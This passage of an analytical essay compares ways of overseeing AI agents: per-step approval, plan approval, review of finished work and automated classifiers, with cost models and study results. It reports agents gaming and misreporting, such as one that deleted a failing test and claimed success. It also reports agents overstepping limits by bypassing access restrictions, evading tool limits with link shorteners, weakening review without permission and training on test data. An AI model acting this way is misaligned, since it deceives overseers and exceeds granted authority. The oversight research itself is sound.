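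Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. In the third, participants wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Standing rules |
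|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjustment for the particular actions and their order. They also blocked 14.5 points less than screening by a model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

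The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead were ones a participant had approved when asked. Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for these actions, and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because participants didn't know what would come up that day, but it left them no better protected than before.

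It's harder to explain why people with standing rules approved more overreach when asked. They saw only the prompts that their own "ask" rules produced, and the strictest participants had already blocked some actions with "never", so the remaining decisions would come disproportionately from lenient people. That can't be the whole explanation, because overreach also went ahead more often overall, even counting the actions that the rules blocked. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set up a policy, but Yan's data can't show whether they did.

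Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88 percent of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Better evidence of poor decisions comes from questions Yan asked beforehand. Participants with standing rules later received prompts for 56 overreach actions that they had said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

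Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. The screening model flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven that the tasks required. Participants who were asked only about flagged actions spent about 12 seconds on each permission prompt, compared with about 8 seconds for those asked to approve every action, yet they blocked slightly less overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic found after 50. But it does suggest that showing people fewer prompts won't necessarily improve their decisions.

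Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A company that judged its permission system by asking users how much control they felt would have missed the difference in protection.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to even out the groups, so not everyone in the study was randomly assigned. Among the 94 people from the random stage, standing rules did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than approval of every action, but only 16 of those people had standing rules. The simulation also involved no real money or data.

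### What a refusal rate measures

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex and that they examine plans more closely.

Neither figure is a detection rate. A detection rate is the share of bad requests that people refuse, whereas a refusal rate is the share of all requests that they refuse, good or bad. If *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests refused and *f* the share of good requests refused, then

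refusal rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Very different reviewers can produce the same 3 percent.

| Bad requests (*p*) | Bad requests refused (*d*) | Good requests refused (*f*) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | 3% | 3% |

The first reviewer is perfect. The third catches dangerous commands only as often as Anthropic's testers did, and nearly all the requests this reviewer refuses are harmless. Most of Claude's commands are probably safe, so even an ideal reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic needed the experiment because researchers can measure how many bad requests people miss only by planting commands they know to be dangerous.

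Participants in Yan's first group refused 59.6 percent of overreach and 5.9 percent of the required actions. Since 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, they refused about 27 percent of all requests. If only one action in a hundred had been overreach and they had refused each kind at the same rate, they would have refused about 6 percent of all requests while still refusing 59.6 percent of overreach.

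The 39 percent rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret because a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If each plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each at the 3 percent rate for single commands, they would reject 39 percent of plans without examining any decision more closely than they examine a command. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so many rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than a fault in the plan.

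Even so, people probably have more to contribute to a plan than to a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A user who has chosen the goal can tell whether a plan serves it, but may have no opinion on which command should come next.

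### From approving to interrupting

Many users have stopped approving each step. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter for a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

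These settings make the 97 percent approval rate look worse. Users are most likely to write rules for commands they approve constantly, and those commands then stop producing prompts. The remaining prompts should be for less routine commands, yet users still approve nearly all of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people's oversight of Claude changes with experience. New users let every action run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rises to more than 40 percent as they gain experience, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reposts the main findings. The Decoder reports that the experienced users in this comparison had roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to The Greek Courier's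 copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Experienced users may therefore be replacing approval with supervision, watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But their higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they pay closer attention. Users who are asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. An interruption can also come too late, because the agent is already acting.

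The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may come from people taking a while to find the setting they wanted. And people who distrusted the agent were probably less likely to stay for 750 sessions.

Watching an agent also takes longer than it used to. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A user who leaves the agent alone for that long can't interrupt it and has to judge the work afterwards.

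People who oversee agents have a lot to review. In the sessions from October to April, each instruction led the agent to take about ten actions and produce about 2,400 words of output on average. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users among its business customers produce about 25 percent more pull requests, although teams that adopt auto mode may already have been more productive.

Knowing the subject seems to help people steer an agent without controlling every step. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4 percent of those with novices. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. The comparison is partly circular, because the model that rated each user's expertise factored in whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Anthropic couldn't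 observe whether people later used or discarded the finished code, so its data provide no acceptance rate for completed work to compare with the figures for commands and plans.

### Checking a finished task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that tested how well people find errors in an agent's completed work. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, lets users edit its plan, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

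In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended in a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

A full log didn't solve the problem, because people found it long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

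The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the written explanation and 65 percent with the checklist. Each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, so the tasks may account for much of the difference.

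The participants' reasons are more informative than these percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The steps outlined in the flowchart were fine, but the agent had carried one out incorrectly, and the flowchart didn't show that. If developers trained agents on approvals like these, the agents might learn to look reasonable, much as Prat's doctors prescribed whatever made them look skilled.

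A sensible plan can create the same false confidence before work begins. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the computer scientist Gaole He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. So although users reject many plans, taking part in planning may not help them recognize which results to believe.

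For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising features into a new display, which showed the checklist and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the log and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely but had a soft limit of five minutes per task. This table's counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

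| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer correct answers.

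The new display's effect on confidence is more troubling. With the original display, participants felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so they could have used their doubts to decide when to look again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. This finding is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition, and the confidence interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero.

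The checklist may have caused some of the overconfidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. A real system would have the same problem unless something other than the agent verified the requirements.

The Microsoft participants caught 54 percent of the wrong answers, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The Microsoft participants knew their job was to find mistakes, had several minutes for each task and saw a wrong answer half the time. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else when their only dangerous command appeared. Because of these differences, the results don't show that people are better at judging results than commands.

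### Misleading reports and missing evidence

The agents in the Microsoft studies made honest mistakes, as far as anyone could tell, but some agents also overstate the quality of their work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for this in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the staff of Transluce, the AI research organization that ran the study. A language model read each transcript and applied a detailed rubric.

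Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent, for instance by merging changes into a project's main version without authorization or by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved them. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.1 percent and zero. Zhang counted a case as severe only if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, so milder exaggeration was presumably more common. The rates differ so much between the two sets of sessions that it is risky to apply either set's rates to another organization.

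In one case, an agent updating a set of tests couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported, with a check mark, that it had converted the tests. A reviewer who read the report and ran the remaining tests would have found nothing wrong. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new code would show the missing test, but only to someone who looked for deletions.

Other conduct leaves no trace in the finished work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior the company found in Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged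 to American government agencies.

For example, any effects of the submitted form would fall on whoever runs the website, not on the person who receives the finished work. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. Its report describes examples but gives no rate, so it shows that agents do such things but not how often.

Step-level approval would have shown these actions to a reviewer, but the reviewer might still have approved them. A request to open a shortened link looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the agent is using it to avoid a restriction.

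### AI supervisors during and after a task

Since people miss so much, developers may want other models to do more of the reviewing. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether models are better at correcting an agent's mistakes while it works or after it has finished. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records in a simulated back office for an online retailer. The researchers selected 62 failed runs in which the agents rarely succeeded when restarted partway through.

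For the review afterwards, the researchers gave a model the entire run, told it that the run had failed, and had it choose one action to replace. They restored the simulation to the moment before that action, substituted the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The model's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so recoveries that would have happened anyway don't count toward it.

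In live review, the model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it was executed. The model could replace only one action per run and didn't know how the run would end. The researchers mixed in 25 successful runs to measure false alarms. Four models did both kinds of review.

| Model | Improvement from reviewing afterwards (percentage points) | Improvement from reviewing live (percentage points) | Failing runs in which it stepped in | Successful runs in which it stepped in |
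|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly worse live, by 14.5 points. In 81 percent of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, while the other supervisors did this less than half the time. It also tended to step in early. The agent then had more information but still had to make the important decision, and could get it wrong again.

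For the other three models, Canale and Soulis found no reliable difference between live and later review, even though the models reviewing afterwards had the advantage of seeing the whole run and having the information that it had failed. People who check finished work normally have to discover the failure themselves. With only 62 runs, though, the experiment could have missed differences of several points.

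The models also stepped in on nearly every failing run and left most successful ones alone, but a single correction raised the success rate by less than half. The models were better at recognizing that a run needed help than at finding an action that would fix it. If a reviewer can only allow or refuse actions, the agent has to find the fix.

All the agents were trying to do the task, so the results may not carry over to an agent that conceals what it is doing. The experiment also had no human reviewers for comparison. A run contained 17 irreversible actions on average, so a person who approved each one would reach the 50th prompt during the third run. By their 50th prompt, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty.

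## Choosing between step, plan and whole-trajectory approval

In the experiments, neither approving single commands nor checking finished work was reliable enough to use everywhere, so the choice depends on the task. Ouchi's and Eisenhardt's conditions are a good starting point for making it, but a user of an AI agent also has to consider that the agent can't share a loss and that a single action can do permanent damage.

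### Six questions to ask about an action

A single task often includes actions that need different kinds of approval. For example, a coding agent might edit files in a sandbox for an hour and then release the result to customers. The following questions therefore work better when applied to each kind of action than to the task as a whole.

| Question | Favors checking before the action | Favors checking the finished work |
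|---|---|---|
| Can anyone specify the right step in advance? | Yes | No |
| Can the reviewer see the step and judge it? | Yes | No |
| Can anyone measure the result in time to act on it? | No | Yes |
| How much does luck affect the result? | A lot | A little |
| Who bears the loss? | Outsiders, or a user who can't afford it | A user who can reject the work and start again |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Yes |

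If someone can specify the right step beforehand, software can often enforce it without human approval. For example, a sandbox can stop an agent from writing outside one folder. Human approval makes more sense for actions that a reviewer can recognize as right or wrong but couldn't have specified beforehand.

Bad conduct can still lead to a good result by luck. If an agent alters a database without a backup, usually nothing goes wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the result will approve.

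The loss may also fall on people who never agreed to the work, and rejecting the work afterwards doesn't help them. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent changes other people's circumstances when it sends a message, cancels a booking or edits a shared document.

The hardest case is an irreversible action that nobody can judge. Approval beforehand is then a formality because the approver can't tell whether the action is good, and review afterwards is too late to undo it. The user can withhold permission, limit the damage the action could do, or rely on the agent's training.

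*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has a similar list of criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, and ranks reversibility as the most important. It adds two criteria that the table lacks. The first is whether a person has time to review an action before it has to happen. If not, approving each action isn't an option. The second is whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads, since a normally reliable agent may then do what the attacker wants.

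### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is harder to judge than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup therefore lets the user undo the deletion of a file, but not a leak.

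Undoing an agent's action also gets harder with time. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. A merge kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. Reviewing soon after an action can therefore save more work than reviewing at the end of a long session.

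Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for effects such as disclosure to outsiders. About 62 percent were R0 and 21 percent were R4. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the old ones, and 67 were more cautious. Since one of the scale's inventors couldn't reproduce about half of these ratings, users shouldn't rely heavily on a tool's label.

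Still, even a rough scale can reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, for about 22 percent of actions. They would also have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a specific action. A simpler rule that required approval only for actions that change something would have done so in 18 of the 29, with almost as many prompts.

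All 11 extra cases came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read private data. So whether an action is dangerous can depend on what the agent did earlier, which a person looking at a single prompt may not know. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would have refused these actions.

### A model of approval costs

Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a small probability *p* of causing a loss *H*. Without any review, the expected loss is *pTH*. Approving a step costs *t*, and step review prevents a share *d* of the harm. Reviewing the finished task costs *R* and finds a share *D* of the harm, but only a share *s* of harm is still reversible by then. Adding the cost of review to the remaining loss gives

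step review: *Tt* + *pTH*(1 − *d*)

end review: *R* + *pTH*(1 − *sD*).

Step review is therefore cheaper when

*pTH*(*d* − *sD*) > *Tt* − *R*.

In a hypothetical task with 100 steps, each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so the expected loss is $1,000. Each approval costs $0.20 and catches 13.6 percent of harmful steps, the rate for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The final review costs $10 and finds 60 percent of the harm.

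| Share of harm still reversible at the end | Step review | End review | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $884 | $470 | End review, by $414 |
| 0.5 | $884 | $710 | End review, by $174 |
| 0.1 | $884 | $950 | Step review, by $66 |

The two cost the same when about 21 percent of the harm is reversible. The user can also raise this share, *s*, by having the agent work on a copy or keep backups. That might raise it from 0.1 to 0.9, which would cut the cost of end review by $480. Step review by people this inattentive would save only $136, even if it were free.

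A mixture can do better than either form alone. Suppose half of the expected loss comes from five irreversible steps and half from 95 reversible ones. The user approves only the five irreversible steps, for $1, and reviews the whole task at the end, for $10. If the user catches 17 percent of the irreversible harm, the rate for Anthropic's testers early in a session, that prevents $85 of losses. The final review recovers 60 percent of the $500 expected loss from the reversible steps, or $300. The total cost, including the remaining losses, is $626, compared with $710 for end review alone.

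This requires each irreversible step to carry 19 times as much expected loss as an ordinary one. It also assumes that fewer prompts keep the user more alert, which Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt. At the average rate of 13.6 percent, the mixture would cost $643, slightly more than approving all 100 steps and also reviewing the result ($635). The mixture's main advantage is that the user answers 95 fewer prompts for roughly the same protection.

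### Using an automated reviewer for steps

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The ranking changes if we use that rate and leave the cost of a check at $0.20, which is probably too high for software. These are the total costs when half the harm is reversible.

| Arrangement | Person approves steps | Classifier checks steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, no end review | $884 | $130 |
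| End review only | $710 | $710 |
| Five irreversible steps, plus end review | $626 | $266 |
| Every step, plus end review | $635 | $107 |

With the classifier, step review is cheaper than end review even if all the harm is reversible. At *s* = 0.5, it would still be cheaper if the classifier caught only a third of the harm. This margin matters because the 89 percent figure comes from clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode, cites Anthropic's rates of 17 percent missed and 0.4 percent false alarms in real use. It found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because auto mode didn't check file edits.

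The last row of the table assumes that a person reviewing the finished task finds 60 percent of what the classifier missed. Anthropic's testers were less than half as good at catching the classifier's misses as at catching dangerous commands in general. If the catch rate for end review fell by the same proportion, the review would cost $10 and save about $13. Asking a person to approve every step as well would cost $20 and save about $6. Asking only about the five irreversible steps would cost $1 and save about $3.

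Anthropic describes a block of this kind from its own use of Claude Code. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. If the report had been published, a final review could not have undone it.

A better automated reviewer may cost more per check. In the experiment by Canale and Soulis, the two best live supervisors wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per check, compared with about 1,000 for the weakest. One of them was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download. The experiment had too few supervisors, only five, to establish a rule, but the result suggests that users shouldn't choose a reviewer on price per check alone.

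### Where the numbers come from and what they omit

Only the rates for step review (13.6, 17 and 89 percent) come from measurements. The number of steps, the probability and size of the loss, the reversible shares and the review costs are invented. The review costs correspond to 12 seconds and 10 minutes of work at $60 an hour. Much lower stakes would change the answer. If the chance of harm at each step were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10, and doing no review would be cheapest.

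The 60 percent figure for end review is also invented, but studies give a rough idea of the range. The Microsoft participants caught 54 percent of wrong answers. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged completed agent runs that all contained an error. They noticed it in 7 of 23 sessions (30 percent) with an ordinary chat display and in 15 of 23 (65 percent) when they could also see a diagram of the agent's workflow. People who looked only at the output noticed it in one session out of ten.

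At *s* = 0.5, end review beats human step review if the reviewer finds at least about a quarter of the harm. A careful reviewer probably finds that much, but one who only glances at the output may not. However, both studies measured how well people find wrong results, and finding a harmful action behind a correct result could be much harder.

Serious harm may also be harder to find than minor harm, but the model uses one detection rate for both. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways that agents fail. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that a review could find most of the problems and still miss the ones that cause most of the loss.

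An average also hides how large a single loss can be. In the example, about 90 percent of tasks cause no loss, and nearly all the others cause a loss of $10,000 or more. A user who couldn't afford that should spend more on prevention than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing good actions and the time an agent spends waiting for an answer.

The model treats steps as independent, although one mistake can spoil everything after it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect. It lets *c* be the cost of reviewing an action, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When *h* is less than *c*, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

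(*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*),

up to a maximum of 1. In its examples, the agent should take 78 percent of actions without review if the harm is about a third of the review cost, and 8 percent if it is four fifths. If the harm exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything.

That last recommendation is much too strict for a real reviewer, because the formula assumes that review prevents all the harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors prevents only 0.136*h*, so if errors don't spread, review is worthwhile only when the harm is more than seven times the cost of reviewing.

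Mistakes also waste the work that follows them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time needed to confirm that work is correct, look back for the first error, correct it and redo the later steps. An algorithm chooses the checkpoints that minimize the total time. In one example, an agent gets its five steps right with probabilities of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, checking after the second, third and fifth takes the least time.

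In a test with 48 people supervising a simulated agent, checking at the method's chosen points reduced completion time by 13.5 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. The model assumes that users recognize every error when they check, and it measures losses only in time. The model is therefore a good guide for long, reversible work with frequent mistakes, but not for an action that could leak a password.

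### What approving a plan can and can't do

A user who is asked to approve a plan can catch a misunderstanding before it causes harm, reversible or not. If a tenth of the expected loss in the example were visible in the plan and the user caught half of that, plan review would save $50 for a few minutes of reading. Both fractions are invented, but they illustrate how even a poor reading of the plan can be worth the user's time.

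The study by Wu and colleagues indicates which errors a plan might reveal. In two of their four tasks, the mistake was in the request. For example, one request reversed the instructions, telling the agent to summarize the irrelevant articles and file the relevant ones. In the other two tasks, the agent made the mistake, such as accepting a fictional place as a European location. With the workflow diagram, people noticed the mistake in the request in 10 of 11 sessions, but the agent's mistake in only 5 of 12. A plan would show much the same structure as the diagram, so it should be better at revealing a wrong instruction than a wrong judgment about one item. But people saw these diagrams after the work was complete, so the study didn't test plan approval directly.

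A plan also can't show how the agent will behave when something goes wrong. Even with a sensible plan, an agent can overstep its authority, misrepresent what it has done, or keep running without making progress, all of which are among the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit.

An agent can also follow its plan and still fail. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) scores plan adherence separately from success, so an agent that follows a flawed plan perfectly gets a high adherence score, while one that ignores the plan and reaches the right result gets a low one. A departure from the plan is therefore a reason to look more closely, because the agent may have made a mistake or may have learned something the user didn't know when approving the plan.

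### Three tasks

The six questions lead to different arrangements for fixing code, clearing out an inbox and writing a research report.

| | Code with good tests | Deleting old email | Open-ended research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step known in advance | Partly | Yes, if the user can state a rule | Rarely |
| Reviewer can judge a step | A programmer usually can | The owner of the inbox usually can | Often not |
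| Result measurable in time | Mostly, by running tests | No, a loss may surface months later | Only in part |
| Role of luck | Small | Small | Larger, since bad methods can give right answers |
| Who bears the loss | The user, until release | Mostly the user | Anyone who relies on the report |
| Harm reversible | Usually, until release | Until the service purges the messages | Until someone acts on the findings |
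| Suitable approval | End review, with a check before release | Approval of a list, then a delay | Plan approval, then review of changes and evidence |

Zhu and Cai note that programmers can inspect every code change, run tests and often revert what fails. The agent can therefore work freely in a sandbox and submit the whole change for review. Actions with effects outside the sandbox, such as publishing code or changing a live database, need a check before they run.

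Even good tests don't cover everything the user wants. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 software changes that contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests. In an illustrative case, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning, which changes what its score measures. A reviewer should therefore run the tests and also compare the code with the request, especially if the agent wrote the tests.

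An agent that wants to delete 300 emails can ask the user to approve one plan instead of each deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common advice to require confirmation before irreversible actions, including sending emails and deleting files, but 300 prompts would mostly produce fatigue. The agent can propose a rule, show the user the matching messages, and move them to the trash after approval. The user then makes one decision and has time to recover any message that wrongly looked unimportant in the list. Permanent deletion should need a separate decision.

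Sending email is different because the user can't undo it once the recipient has read the message. An agent sorting an inbox also reads text from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack it. So its permission to delete newsletters shouldn't include permission to forward anything.

For a research report, approving each search or calculation makes little sense, because the agent is supposed to discover which ones are useful. The user can contribute more at the start, by deciding what question to ask, what kinds of evidence count and what to do when the evidence conflicts. At the end, the reviewer should trace the most important claims back to their sources. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* recommends finding the action that would support a claim and counting the sources the agent opened, since a cross-check needs more than one.

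Results that look unusually good deserve particular attention. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that improved a model's score by training it on examples from its test data. No single action was dangerous, and the final score looked like success. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to find out where the examples came from.

### Rules for risky actions and evidence about decisions

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. For agents, it recommends human decisions at defined points in a task, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It accepts a role for approval before an action, monitoring while the agent works, review in batches and review with the help of AI. It also recommends monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports, and ways to reverse an agent's effects as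 well as stop it.

The guidance fits the cost model well. Under both, reviewers should check a few important actions rather than all of them, and recovery is part of oversight. The guidance gives no formula for setting the thresholds, so a company that follows it still has to estimate how much its reviewers catch.

It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. When harm is rare, a user needs a long record to establish that reliability. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one step in a thousand is harmful, the user needs about 3,000 steps without harm, or 30 tasks of the length in the example. If reviewers notice only 60 percent of harmful steps, the user needs about 5,000 steps in which they notice no harm. The record would be weaker evidence of reliability after an update to the model, or if the agent behaved well only to gain trust.

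Zhu and Cai propose a stricter test, under which an agent gains more authority only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. A good record lowers the estimate of *p* in the cost model, but their test also requires evidence about *D* and *s*. Their test seems better for rare and severe harm, because a hundred uneventful tasks don't show that anyone could repair the damage if the next one failed.

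Sun and colleagues want a monitoring model to find decisions that change what the result means and show the user the evidence for each. Their system checks the plan for important choices left open, reviews changes of approach during the work, and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An agent that drops incomplete records from a data set might trigger such a review, even though the action is easy to reverse and most rules about risk would allow it.

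The researchers tried the system on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more, so the monitor asked the user. In another, a new method beat the old one only with a larger search budget, and the monitor reported that the comparison was unfair. The agent disclosed the main problem in all five cases with the system and in none without it. Because the researchers chose tasks with known problems, these cases don't show how often the system would find problems or raise false alarms in ordinary work.

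The benchmark results are less encouraging. Even with the evidence organized for them, the best model averaged 0.73 out of 1 for explaining what had changed in the 500 hidden code changes, and the worst averaged 0.16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, organizing the evidence raised the score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67 but left the score for explaining the change at 0.60. Models also did worse on longer records. In real coding sessions, three models working from the original record cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third. Organizing the evidence raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

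Rules based on reversibility can stop an agent from publishing a confidential file but not from choosing a misleading statistic, which a review of important decisions might catch. Since that review might not stop the file from being published, a company that uses agents for research on confidential data needs both the rules and the review. It can limit the number of human approvals by having software check routine actions.
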